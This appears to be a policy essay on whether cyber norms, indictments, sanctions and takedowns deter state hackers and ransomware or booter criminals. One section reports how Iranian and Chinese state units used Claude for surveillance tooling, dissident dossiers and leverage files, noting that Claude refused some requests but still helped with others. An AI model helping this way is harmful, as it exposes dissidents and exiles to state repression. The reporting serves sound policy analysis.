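Volt Typhoon continued its operations after that exposure, and after the FBI and its partners dismantled the KV-botnet, a network of hijacked routers that the group used to hide its activity, in the winter of 2023–24. *Silent Train* (2026), published in October by the American telecommunications company Lumen, describes the system that replaced the botnet. The group connects to its targets through short chains of hijacked routers, internet-connected devices and business equipment, cleans up after each operation and then builds a new chain. Lumen has notified hundreds of victims since 2023, including telecommunications companies, defence contractors, and water, energy and transport operators. Its investigations uncovered four confirmed campaigns and one probable campaign that used previously unknown software flaws. Hawaii, California and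 Texas were the most frequent targets.

In *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, Kapko (2026) reports that Volt Typhoon could rebuild a chain with different equipment in under two minutes, and that sessions lasted about four hours on average. Michael Horka, Lumen's lead researcher, told Kapko that this makes the system very hard to disrupt because there is no single network to take down. He also warned that Lumen had not seen everything the group did. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said the group had also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

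Lumen first saw consistent use of the new system in November 2023, shortly before the takedown began, and use increased afterwards. The takedown probably accelerated a change the group had already planned. Either way, the group changed its methods but kept its aim, which is displacement rather than deterrence.

Other Chinese groups work in similar ways. In April 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in Britain, Germany, Japan and elsewhere warned about covert networks of hijacked devices, naming Volt Typhoon and another group, Flax Typhoon (Bloomberg Government, *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices*, 2026). In August American authorities disrupted a China-backed campaign that had used such devices for years against important industries and federal agencies, according to Jones (*Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US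 critical infrastructure*, 2026).

Whether Volt Typhoon has broken the norm depends on how literally one reads it. American officials treat the intrusions as irresponsible and dangerous. But the norm refers to damage and impaired service, and the group has mostly gained access and kept it. A government can prepare for years to switch off an enemy's electricity in wartime without violating the text. Such preparation still defeats the norm's purpose, which is to keep civilian services out of these conflicts.

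The group's extreme secrecy doesn't show that China fears being blamed, because hackers have to hide to keep their access either way. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had made ambiguous remarks at a meeting with American officials in Geneva in December 2024. Most of the Americans present took the remarks as a tacit admission of the infrastructure hacking and a warning about Taiwan. If they were right, China saw some advantage in letting Washington know, and a norm does little to restrain a state from hacking that it is willing to use as a threat.

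China may be saving its access for a war over Taiwan, so the absence of a large attack is weak evidence of restraint. The same caution applies to the malicious software that Nye described in American electricity networks.

### What a broken norm is still good for

Defenders of the norms reply that they were meant to describe the behaviour states can expect of one another, not to enforce it. When a state breaks a norm, others can cite it to call that state out and hold it accountable. The Record's *Cyber norms serving their purpose despite ongoing attacks, says U.S. official* reports this argument, which Liesyl Franz of the US State Department made in early 2024.

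Governments can agree on which norm an attack broke even when they can't agree on what to say about the culprit. In 2021, the United States and its allies blamed China for an espionage campaign against Microsoft Exchange email servers and accused it of irresponsible state behaviour. The European Union did not attribute the campaign to a state-sponsored group, but said the hacking contradicted norms that all UN members had endorsed. NATO only acknowledged its members' attribution and called on China to uphold its commitments.

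A penalty hurts more when many countries impose it. An accuser that can cite a text China has accepted only has to persuade its allies that China did it, not that the conduct is wrong. In the decision rule, a norm can therefore increase the penalty S by making it easier to assemble a coalition, even if the offender feels no shame and the direct norm cost N is close to zero.

There is little evidence that collective accusations change the offender's behaviour. Franz said they seemed to have had at least some effect but did not immediately say what it was. The Record found one effect she had not claimed: Chinese officials had begun to use the language of international rules in their own accusations against the United States, usually without comparable evidence. This shows the norms have some prestige, but also that a state can adopt their vocabulary without changing its conduct.

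The norms also had little visible effect in Russia, where the authorities took little action against ransomware criminals. The same article cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, which concluded from experience since 2015 that agreeing on norms is not enough by itself to secure compliance.

### Norms on military AI

Governments universally agreed on cyber norms partly because those norms did not restrict espionage. They have had more trouble writing norms for military AI because their armed forces want to use it.

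The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The declaration is not legally binding. It calls on states to use military AI consistently with international law, have senior officials oversee high-stakes uses, train the people who operate the systems, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version included a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version later opened for endorsement omitted it.

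A separate series of summits, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), has lost support. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, more than 50 countries endorsed the first summit's document in 2023 and more than 60 endorsed the second's in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the list of 20 principles, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. The Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 endorsements. Neither the United States nor China signed, and Russia, India and Israel are also missing from the Spanish list.

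China had also declined to endorse the 2024 document, mainly because of its wording on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security. Yet in November 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden jointly affirmed that humans should control such decisions. China may therefore have objected more to the document's wording, or to who was asking China to endorse it, than to the principle.

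States have also failed to agree on binding rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one. But the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons.

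The parties gave an expert group until 2028 to draft a text on AI weapons, and postponed the decision on whether it will be binding. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), at about two in the morning on the final night the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three the draft said "elaborate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a significant step forward. Løvold regards it as a process that Russia and the United States can each veto.

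Military AI norms therefore offer little evidence so far about whether norms restrain states. The powers whose conduct matters most have not accepted the main texts, and most of the commitments are too general for an outsider to check. Lessons from cyberspace may help. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a UNIDIR study, examines which of them carry over to military AI, including those on accountability and building confidence between states. But the cyber norms began with a text that the United States, Russia and China had all accepted.

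### Surveillance that no norm clearly forbids

State agencies also use AI to watch their own citizens and exiles. Some of the most detailed public evidence is in Anthropic's September report.

Of the two Iranian units linked to paramilitary and domestic security bodies, one belonged to an organisation that had seven departments and offices across the provinces and claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. That unit used Claude to build a web interface for Arman, a case-management system that recorded each person's national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts. It also analysed 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit, based in Qom, relied on Claude for its engineering work. Its tools included a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times utility, that collected the identities of social media users.

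In the Chinese cases, AI became part of ordinary office work. A local state security bureau used Claude to produce daily briefings on dissidents abroad, then wrote a manual so the rest of the bureau could do the same. It also asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. A user linked to a police academy obtained guidance naming ten private citizens for "control", which included intercepting people who planned to file official complaints and closely monitoring others. In another case, one operator did the work of a team of analysts, compiling files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong practitioners and Taiwanese Christians. The files included a section on leverage officials could use against each person.

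Anthropic was less sure who ran a Chinese operation that summarised 15 to 30 or more news articles a day for officials, with medium confidence that it was a contractor and not a state body. The report also describes failures of Anthropic's safeguards. Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling but failed to refuse many of their requests for surveillance software, and it gave the police academy user the guidance after refusing a related request.

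No norm agreed between states clearly forbids state agencies from using AI for surveillance. The closest of the 11 UN cyber norms recommends that states respect human rights and UN resolutions on privacy. Those resolutions object to surveillance that is unlawful or arbitrary, and a government that writes its own surveillance laws will say that its surveillance is neither. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects privacy in similar terms. Iran is a party, while China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

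Norms between states also depend on an injured state with a reason to complain. When a government spies on its own citizens, the victims have no other government to speak for them. But surveillance of exiles can infringe the sovereignty of the country where they live, so Canada could object to Chinese officials scouting a march in Vancouver. If the officials only collect public information from a desk in China, however, Canada would struggle to say which rule they have broken. In these cases, the consequences came from Anthropic, which banned the accounts under its own usage policy.

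### Which acts norms have reached

The best candidate for a cyber norm that restrained a state is the one against commercial theft, which may have held China back between about 2015 and 2017, though it probably needed the threat of sanctions to work. The circumstances were also favourable. Xi had made the promise in person, it covered a narrow kind of theft that China could give up without giving up espionage, and Chinese companies had American business to lose.

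Volt Typhoon's targets have far greater military value, and China would most need access to them in a war, when foreign disapproval would matter least. Governments use domestic surveillance to hold on to power, which matters more to them than their reputation abroad. Ordinary espionage is outside the norms because every major power wants to continue it.

This pattern suggests that a norm requiring human control over nuclear launch decisions might work, since neither the United States nor China gains much by handing those decisions to a machine, and each has reason to fear that the other will. A norm against AI surveillance of dissidents seems less promising, because security ministries would have to give up something they value while no rival state gave up anything in return.

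## Do indictments and sanctions deter state hackers?

Since 2014 the United States has published criminal charges against Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean hackers whose governments will almost certainly never hand them over. These charges are known as bare indictments, and the US Treasury often adds financial sanctions. A few hackers seem to have stopped after prosecutors named them. Hackers who steal for money have mostly continued, and the evidence about spies is ambiguous.

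### What the hacker loses

An indictment alone mainly restricts travel. The hacker can live normally at home but risks arrest in any country that cooperates with the United States, even one without an extradition treaty. Nguyen's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *Facing the Faceless Adversaries*, gives the example of Roman Seleznev, a wealthy Russian cybercriminal. American authorities secured his arrest during a family holiday in the Maldives, which has no such treaty.

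The hacker also loses anonymity, because prosecutors publish names and aliases, often with photographs, and describe how the group worked. The charges embarrass the employer too, since charging an army officer implies that the army gave the orders. They also give American authorities a legal basis for seizing web domains and online accounts.

Financial sanctions work through the banking system. According to SC Magazine, the Treasury's 2022 sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry froze any assets it had under American jurisdiction and barred Americans from dealing with it. An officer paid in rials with no foreign bank account loses almost nothing. A hacker who holds cryptocurrency or works for a company with foreign customers has more to lose, because many foreign banks refuse sanctioned clients to protect their own access to the American market. The ban on dealings also covers services,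 so an American AI developer cannot legally sell a sanctioned hacker access to its models.

Help Net Security's *Sanctions won't stop cyberattacks, but they can still "bite"* summarises the findings of a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence research institute in London. The taskforce found that asset freezes and travel bans largely fail to deter foreign intelligence officers. Sanctions do more damage to the businesses that hackers rely on, such as hosting companies, contractors with customers abroad, and "mixers", which hide where cryptocurrency came from. Sanctions that arrive late or come from only one country have little practical effect.

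### How many people the United States has charged

In *Persistent Enforcement* (2020), Carnegie Endowment for International Peace researchers Hinck and Maurer counted 24 cases since 2014 in which a foreign state was known or believed to be behind hacking or an online influence operation. Seven cases involved Chinese hackers, seven Iranians, six Russians, three Syrians and one a North Korean. Police had arrested about six (6%) of the 93 people in these cases.

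Nguyen's dataset is larger, with 50 indictments announced between January 2012 and March 2022. But it leaves out Syria and includes 21 cases against Russians with no evident link to their government, some of whom were already in custody when the charges became public. Excluding those cases leaves 29. Neither count is recent, and indictments have continued. In March 2025 the Justice Department charged 12 Chinese contractors and police officers, and in August 2026 it charged 17 Iranians.

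The 6% figure overstates a state hacker's risk of arrest because it covers only people whom prosecutors had identified and charged. So if an indictment alone deters state hackers, the effect must come mostly from something other than the threat of prison.

### Status, thrills and money

Nguyen argues that an indictment can deter hackers by labeling them criminals. Criminologists have found that the likelihood of arrest deters people more than the punishment that follows, partly because arrest damages their standing with others. Nguyen compares publishing an indictment to arresting someone from a distance, since it threatens the hacker's status and creates a risk of capture. An indictment might also cause shame, but Nguyen sets this aside because cyberattackers show little sign of it.

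How much the label matters depends on what the hacker wants:

- Hackers who seek status, for themselves or their country, lose part of what they were trying to gain. In the decision rule, the benefit B falls.
- Those who hack for excitement gain little from each attack, so even a modest risk of arrest can outweigh it. Here the expected penalty, p × S, rises above a small B.
- Hackers who want money keep the money. The label takes nothing from B, and the added risk is small beside a theft worth millions.

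Because responsibility for an officer's acts falls partly on the state that employs him, Nguyen expects governments to feel the insult too.

Nguyen tested this by studying American indictments under the main federal hacking law. She inferred each group's motive from whom it attacked, what it took and what it did with the proceeds, then compared its activity shortly before and after the charges became public. Her evidence came from court documents, press releases, news reports and security companies' findings. The table shows five of the main cases.

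| Group and date of charges | People charged | Motive, according to Nguyen | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese army Unit 61398, May 2014 | 5 | Prestige | Detected Chinese break-ins fell |
| Mabna Institute, Iran, March 2018 | 9 | Prestige | Nguyen found no deterrence |
| SamSam attackers, Iran, November 2018 | 2 | Thrill | No further known SamSam attacks |
| Lazarus Group, North Korea, February 2021 | 3 | Profit | Thefts continued |
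| APT40, China, July 2021 | 4 | Prestige | An angry response, and no sign of deterrence |

Three of the five match the theory. Nguyen explains the other two, Mabna and APT40, by adding a different condition for each.

### North Korea's thieves

The Lazarus case is the strongest evidence for Nguyen's claim about money. Lazarus is the name security companies give to hackers working for North Korea's military intelligence agency, the Reconnaissance General Bureau. Prosecutors alleged that three of them tried to steal or extort $1.3 billion from banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and other targets. Nguyen calculates that they took more than $872.5 million between December 2015 and August 2020.

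Nguyen notes that the thefts exceed 3% of North Korea's estimated economic output for 2020, but they took place over almost five years, so they averaged about 0.7% of output a year. That is still a remarkable amount for three people to steal, and it is probably more important to the government than its size alone would make it, because sanctions leave few other ways to earn foreign money.

The United States had already charged one of the three defendants in September 2018, but the thefts alleged in the later indictment continued for almost two more years. In March 2022, about a year after that indictment became public, Lazarus stole more than $600 million in cryptocurrency, according to two security firms.

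Sanctions may have reduced the value of these thefts without stopping them. The London taskforce found that North Korean hackers struggle to turn stolen cryptocurrency into usable money. If laundering took half of a $600 million theft, the remaining $300 million would still far exceed the cost of the operation. A government that needs a fixed amount of cash might respond by stealing more.

### The SamSam attackers

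SamSam was ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Prosecutors said two Iranians used it against more than 200 victims, including hospitals and city governments, collecting over $6 million and causing more than $30 million in damage. The two did not appear to work for the state, so the case is only indirect evidence about state hackers.

A security researcher described a SamSam attack only four days before the charges against two men became public on 28 November 2018, and specialists have reported none since. The FBI still listed both men as fugitives in 2021, so prison doesn't explain why the reports stopped.

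Nguyen believes the hackers did it for the thrill. Their average ransom demand never exceeded about $51,600, although they could probably have used their software to extract more from richer companies. They chose victims the public would pity, never sold the software to other criminals, and named one of its files after Sophos, a security company that was investigating them.

However, $6 million is a lot of money for two people in Iran, and Nguyen starts by assuming that hackers who take money want profit. If these two did, the sudden end of SamSam contradicts the theory.

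The timing also has a rival explanation. On the day the charges became public, the Treasury sanctioned two other Iranians who had converted SamSam ransom payments into rials, and published their cryptocurrency addresses. That could have made the ransoms harder to cash. The attackers may also have switched to different software. Nguyen replies that security companies can usually recognise known attackers, so the lack of reports is some evidence that they stopped. That makes a full return to the same methods unlikely, but two people who changed their tools and picked quieter victims would be much harder to recognise.

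### The coalition against APT40

APT40, a Chinese group that American prosecutors linked to the Ministry of State Security, stole research on submersibles, aircraft, genetic sequencing and diseases such as Ebola. Nguyen regards scientific progress as a source of national prestige for China, so her theory predicted that the charges would work as a deterrent. The United States made them public on 19 July 2021, the day it and its allies jointly accused China over the Microsoft Exchange hacking. A Chinese state newspaper called the accusations a "huge lie" and threatened retaliation.

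Nguyen thinks the joint statements drew attention away from the indictment. News coverage focused on the coalition, and Britain's statement accused China of failing to keep its 2015 promises. She argues that a country becomes an outcast for committing a crime but only looks uncooperative for breaking a promise. She compares the accusation to a claim for breach of contract. Some legal theorists think a party should break a contract when compensation costs less than keeping it.

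This may be right, but the evidence is weak. Nguyen treats China's indignation in 2014 as a sign that the charges had hurt, and its greater indignation in 2021 as a sign that the message had failed. She notes that an official spokesman mostly appealed to international norms in 2014, whereas the 2021 reply was unofficial and more threatening. But the tone of a reply is poor evidence of what hackers did afterwards. Counts of APT40's break-ins before and after July 2021 would be a better test.

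### Can outsiders tell what a hacker wants?

The theory's predictions depend on motive, and Nguyen uses a lot of judgement in classifying motives. She classes the 2015 theft of 22 million people's records from the US government's personnel office as profit-seeking because the data was very valuable, although there was no sign that anyone had sold it. She classes a 2009 campaign against Google and other companies as prestige-seeking, although the intellectual property it sought was also valuable. She classes the 2021 theft of customer data from the phone company T-Mobile as thrill-seeking, although someone offered the data for sale at less than a cent per record.

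Each choice is defensible, but another researcher could reverse any of them and get a different result. The test would be stronger if researchers assigned the motives without knowing whether the attackers had stopped.

Ordinary espionage fits the scheme badly. An intelligence officer who copies personnel files does so on orders, because his agency wants the information. He is probably not after prestige, excitement or money beyond his salary. The same problem weakens Nguyen's claim that Chinese hackers shifted towards profit after 2014 because charges had deterred the prestige-seekers. The later cases include Chinese army officers charged with stealing data from Equifax, a credit-reporting company. If taking large amounts of personal data counts as profit-seeking, a change in what spies collect would look like a change of motive.

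There are few cases, and a group that seems to dissolve after an indictment may reappear under a new name. Nguyen's finding that charges don't stop profitable theft is the best supported, because continued attacks are easier to see than restraint. The finding about status depends heavily on the 2014 case, where Chinese military reform and the threat of sanctions could also explain the outcome.

### Sanctions as a threat

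Nguyen also argues that threatening sanctions deters more than imposing them. Her main example is the Mabna Institute, an Iranian company whose hackers stole academic research. In March 2018 the United States charged nine of its members and sanctioned them on the same day. Nguyen argues that this undermined the indictment because the hackers then had nothing more to fear.

Suppose a hacker has foreign savings worth 100 and sees a 30% chance of losing them if he continues. Continuing costs him an expected 30. Once the Treasury has frozen the savings, the next attack costs him nothing more. Stigler's thief likewise has no reason for moderation once the penalty has reached its maximum. The freeze can still influence the hacker if stopping might get it lifted. If he sees a 10% chance of that, continuing costs him an expected 10.

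The argument is sound for one person facing one penalty, but punishing one group may make the threat to the next more believable, since a threat that a government never carries out loses credibility. The London taskforce concluded that sanctions have more effect when combined with indictments and diplomatic pressure. Both views may be right, since the taskforce was mainly interested in disrupting operations and Nguyen in changing hackers' minds. The threat of sanctions probably works best on companies with foreign business, as in the weeks before the 2015 pledge between Obama and Xi. A hacker with no foreign savings has little to fear from threatened or actual sanctions.

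### The Iranian hackers sanctioned in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, the United States charged 17 members of the Mabna Institute, including the nine it had originally charged. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026), the company broke into 144 American and 178 foreign universities, largely for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and stole about 31 terabytes of data. The defendants also sold stolen papers and library access through two websites.

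Six days later the Treasury sanctioned five Iranian hackers, four of whom were among the 17 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Treasury sanctions Iranian hackers tied to critical-infrastructure breaches*). The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day* describes a group that has often worked for Iran's intelligence ministry since at least summer 2023. The group broke into energy companies, defence contractors, hospitals and banks, and in summer 2024 it breached several government offices.

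Penalties clearly failed to deter Behzad Mesri, one of the group's two leaders, if the Treasury's account is right. Prosecutors charged him in November 2017 with hacking the television company HBO and demanding about $6 million. The Treasury sanctioned him in March 2018 and again in February 2019, and says he was leading attacks on American infrastructure four years later.

The other members' cases are less informative. Three allegedly took part in the HBO hack, but prosecutors did not name them publicly until 2026, so their later attacks show only that charges against colleagues had not deterred them. None of the nine people charged in 2018 appears in the Treasury's account of the newer group. The university campaign in their indictment ran until at least December 2017, before they were charged. They may have stopped, changed jobs or avoided detection.

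The Treasury says greed drove many of the group's decisions and some members put their own profits ahead of the ministry's work. One is accused of taking over a cryptocurrency wallet holding more than $30,000 in bitcoin. This fits Nguyen's prediction that profit-seekers carry on, though it shows how hard it is to attribute a single motive to a group.

Two members allegedly hacked an Iranian telecommunications company in 2025. Publicising this may hurt them more than the sanctions, because Iranian authorities can arrest them. The State Department offered up to $10 million for information on the whereabouts of five of the defendants, including Mesri. The reward gives friends and colleagues a reason to inform, which could make capture abroad more likely without Tehran's help.

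The sanctions probably add little deterrence. The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranian Intelligence Ministry* (2022) records that the United States sanctioned the ministry for cyberattacks in September 2022, before the intrusions the Treasury now describes. The ministry was already under sanctions for supporting terrorist groups and abusing human rights. The five hackers were among nearly 60 targets in a package that also covered oil traders, ships and missile suppliers, and the package came while Iran was attacking American forces. A government in these circumstances is unlikely to restrain its hackers to avoid five more sanctions.

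### The sceptics and the reply

The best-known sceptic is Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former senior Justice Department official. He and other critics doubt that charges can deter people who will almost certainly never stand trial. He has also pointed out that the fall in Chinese hacking after 2014 could have had other causes. Hinck and Maurer, who are more sympathetic to indictments, acknowledged that Russia had brushed off the charges against its intelligence services and that China was still stealing American intellectual property.

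Other governments can copy the practice. In April 2025, police in the Chinese city of Harbin put three people on a wanted list, alleging they were US National Security Agency agents who had hacked the Asian Winter Games. American intelligence officers could therefore face the same travel limits.

Hinck and Maurer reply that deterrence is only one purpose of criminal charges. Prosecutors must show a grand jury probable cause and be ready to prove the case at trial, so charges make a government's accusation more credible than an unsupported statement. In 2018, for example, charges against Russian intelligence officers supported the finding, which President Trump had disputed, that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election. Charges can also satisfy victims. American banks wanted a public response to attacks that had disrupted their websites between 2011 and 2013, and in 2016 prosecutors charged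 seven Iranians over them.

Charges can also disrupt later operations. Publishing a group's tools and methods helps other organisations recognise the group, which then has to spend time replacing those tools and methods. These aims sometimes conflict. Prosecutors who hope to arrest a hacker on holiday have to keep the indictment secret, so they can't use it to warn or embarrass anyone.

The reply justifies many indictments, but it doesn't answer the sceptics' doubts about deterrence. Because indictments have so many aims, the government can usually claim that a case achieved something. Disruption is easier to check than deterrence, because security companies can measure how long a group takes to resume work. On the present evidence, governments have better reason to publish charges for the information and disruption they provide than in the hope that an intelligence service will stop hacking.

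### Has anyone faced charges for misusing AI?

Governments have prosecuted people for crimes committed with AI, such as making sexual images of children, but those defendants were mostly individuals within reach of the police. No government appears to have charged a state hacker with a crime based on the use of AI itself. The Treasury's account of the Iranian group does not mention AI.

The closest case is from December 2024, when the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation, and said it had used generative AI to produce disinformation with support from Russian military intelligence. AI was part of the accusation, but the legal ground was interference in an American election.

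Prosecutors may not need a special offence for AI-assisted hacking, since American law forbids breaking into a computer whatever tool the hacker uses. But Hinck and Maurer note that intelligence about hackers is often inadmissible in court or would reveal a secret source if used. An American AI developer's records could provide evidence without either problem. The Iranian propaganda staff who told Claude their institutions and job titles left that kind of record.

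Automation may also make naming people less useful. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, Claude did most of the tactical work. An agency that needs fewer skilled operators can more easily replace one who has been publicly identified or can no longer travel.

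## Do legal penalties deter criminal groups?

Criminals respond to a legal penalty mainly when they expect to be caught, and people who steal over the internet from another country seldom do. Police action has frightened off some beginners and cut what ransomware gangs earn from each attack, but the number of attacks has kept rising.

### Certainty and severity

Carnegie Mellon criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes in *Deterrence*, a review of research on ordinary crime, that the chance of arrest deters people more than the length of the sentence. Of the five prison studies he finds convincing, two looked at young people as they became old enough for adult courts, which punish more harshly, and found no clear fall in offending. Another found that longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. California's "three strikes" law, which threatens people with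 25 years or more for a third serious offence, cut arrests among those with two strikes by about 20%, but its cost probably far exceeded the benefit.

The fifth study, a randomised trial with people who had not paid court fines, found a large effect. The threat of prison made many of them pay, even though the term was short, because it was imminent and almost certain. Nagin infers that most of a sentence's deterrent effect comes from its first months, and that adding years to a long sentence adds little.

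In the decision rule, doubling p, the chance of arrest, has the same effect as doubling S, the penalty. Nagin's evidence suggests that doubling p deters crime more, partly because people can lose a job or friends over an arrest, whatever the court later decides.

Certainty also depends on the separate chances of arrest, prosecution, conviction and punishment. Nearly all the evidence concerns arrest. If police arrest 1% of offenders and courts convict 90% of those arrested, an offender's risk of conviction is 0.9%. Convicting everyone arrested would raise that risk to 1%, while arresting 2% of offenders would raise it to 1.8%.

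Researchers disagree about how much the speed of punishment matters for deterrence. A review from NSI (2024), an American research firm, ranks speed second, behind certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin is more doubtful, partly because someone facing prison may prefer to serve the sentence sooner.

The certainty of being caught is low for online crime because the victim, the offender and the computers between them are often in different countries, and many victims never report the crime. Nagin considers the visible presence of police before a crime happens to be their main deterrent effect, and the internet has no obvious equivalent. When German occupiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, while fraud changed less. Most cybercrime is closer to fraud than to street robbery.

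### The market in denial-of-service attacks

The best test of police action against online crime involves "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and many customers are young gamers who want to knock an opponent offline.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured how the number of attacks changed after police and courts acted. Most of the actions affected the whole market at once, so the researchers had no control group. Instead, they built a statistical model that predicted weekly attacks between June 2016 and April 2019 from the growth trend and the time of year, and looked for periods when the real number fell well below the prediction. Their counts came from decoy computers that attackers unknowingly used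 to relay traffic. The running totals that booters display on their own websites showed attacks falling at the same times.

The model showed five significant falls, each close to a known event.

| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016: HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section | 30% | 13 weeks |
| December 2017: a British court sentences a man over the vDOS booter | 24% | 3 weeks |
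| April 2018: police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, and arrest its alleged administrators | 21% | 3 weeks |
| October 2018: an American court sentences a creator of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, around the time of other disruptions | 40% | 8 weeks |
| December 2018: the FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators | 32% | 10 weeks |

Collier and colleagues concluded that sentencing has no consistent effect. Attacks did not fall significantly after the British operator of another booter was sentenced to two years in April 2017. The vDOS result also looks odd by country. Attacks on Russia fell by 37% while attacks on the United States barely changed, a pattern that fear of a British court would not produce.

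Broad takedowns held the market back for longer than narrow ones. The market recovered from the loss of Webstresser within weeks, and attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge for the Dutch police leading the operation. The FBI's action in December 2018 closed two of the three largest sellers, and growth did not resume until March 2019, when one of the two returned under a similar name.

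The cheapest measure, a set of Google adverts, may have been the most effective. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for adverts that appeared when young people in the UK searched for booters, warning them that the attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets had been rising, but they stayed flat during the campaign while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Attacks on British targets began rising again a few months after the adverts stopped. Collier and colleagues think the adverts mostly kept newcomers out. They doubt that the newcomers were weighing up the risk of prison, because booter customers widely believed that the attacks were harmless and more or less legal. If they are right, the adverts worked largely by correcting a mistake about the rules, which is closer to how a norm works than to how a threat does.

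The researchers found the falls first and then looked for events to explain them, which makes it easier to mistake a coincidence for an effect. The advert result comes from one campaign in one country. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing the Aftermath* that similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed short-term effects.

Vu and colleagues studied a larger operation. In December 2022 police seized the web addresses of the 48 largest booters, half of those then operating, and in May 2023 they seized 13 more. British police also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave returned, typically within a day, and all those seized in the second returned within about two days. The new sites had 80 to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones. Attacks fell by 20 to 40% after the first wave but recovered in about six weeks,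 and the second wave had almost no measurable effect.

Few visitors to the seized sites had tried to hide their location, according to *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the same researchers on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper. Police could therefore identify many booter customers. Some sellers gave up, but two major booters survived both waves. Penalties and warnings seem to have more effect on casual buyers than on people who sell to them for a living. Buyers of AI tools for fraud or fake nude images may be similar, but that would need to be tested separately.

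### The operation against LockBit

Ransomware gangs are harder to deter than teenage gamers because they earn far more and know that they are breaking the law. In many of these gangs, a core group writes the software and runs a website for publishing stolen data, while "affiliates" break into victims' networks and pay the core group a share of each ransom.

LockBit was the most active of these gangs in February 2024, when the National Crime Agency, the FBI and other forces took over its servers in Operation Cronos. Police arrested two suspects, in Poland and Ukraine, and used LockBit's website to publish what they had learned. In May, Britain, the United States and Australia imposed sanctions on Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian they named as LockBit's leader. American prosecutors charged him, but he lives in Russia, out of their reach.

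LockBit had a new website within days of the takedown, but its business still suffered. The National Crime Agency said in May that the number of active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69. Affiliates had learned that the police had their details and that the gang could not protect them. Many could join another gang, so their departure from LockBit is better evidence of displacement than of deterrence.

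The operation also weakened the gangs' main selling point, the promise to delete stolen data after payment. Police found that LockBit had kept data belonging to victims who had paid, according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026). Victims who know this have less reason to pay, which reduces every gang's gain from its next attack.

Sanctions on gangs put victims at legal risk, because an American company that pays a sanctioned person can break the law even without knowing who the person is. After the United States sanctioned the Russian gang Evil Corp in December 2019, the gang repeatedly renamed its ransomware, apparently so that victims would keep paying. Governments have since turned to the gangs' suppliers. In 2025 the United States and European countries sanctioned or charged people behind several hosting companies and money-laundering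 services, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*.

### Less money per attack, but more attacks

Total ransom income seems to have peaked in 2023. Banks and other financial companies reported 1,512 incidents and about $1.1 billion in payments that year to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime office (FinCEN, 2025). Payments were 77% higher than in 2022. The number of incidents was almost the same in 2024, at 1,476.

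Estimates from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, show that worldwide ransom payments were roughly flat between 2024 and 2025. Its first estimates were $813 million for 2024 and $820 million for 2025. Chainalysis raises its estimates as it links more payments to gangs. The 2024 figure is now $892 million, and the company expects the 2025 figure to reach about $900 million. The headline fall in 2025, from $892 million to $820 million, compares a revised estimate with a first one.

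Ransomware gangs claimed 50% more attacks in 2025, but the share of victims who paid fell from 63.8% to 28.8%, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Together, these figures imply that about a third fewer victims paid. The median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565, so total income stayed about the same, and average income per claimed attack fell by about a third.

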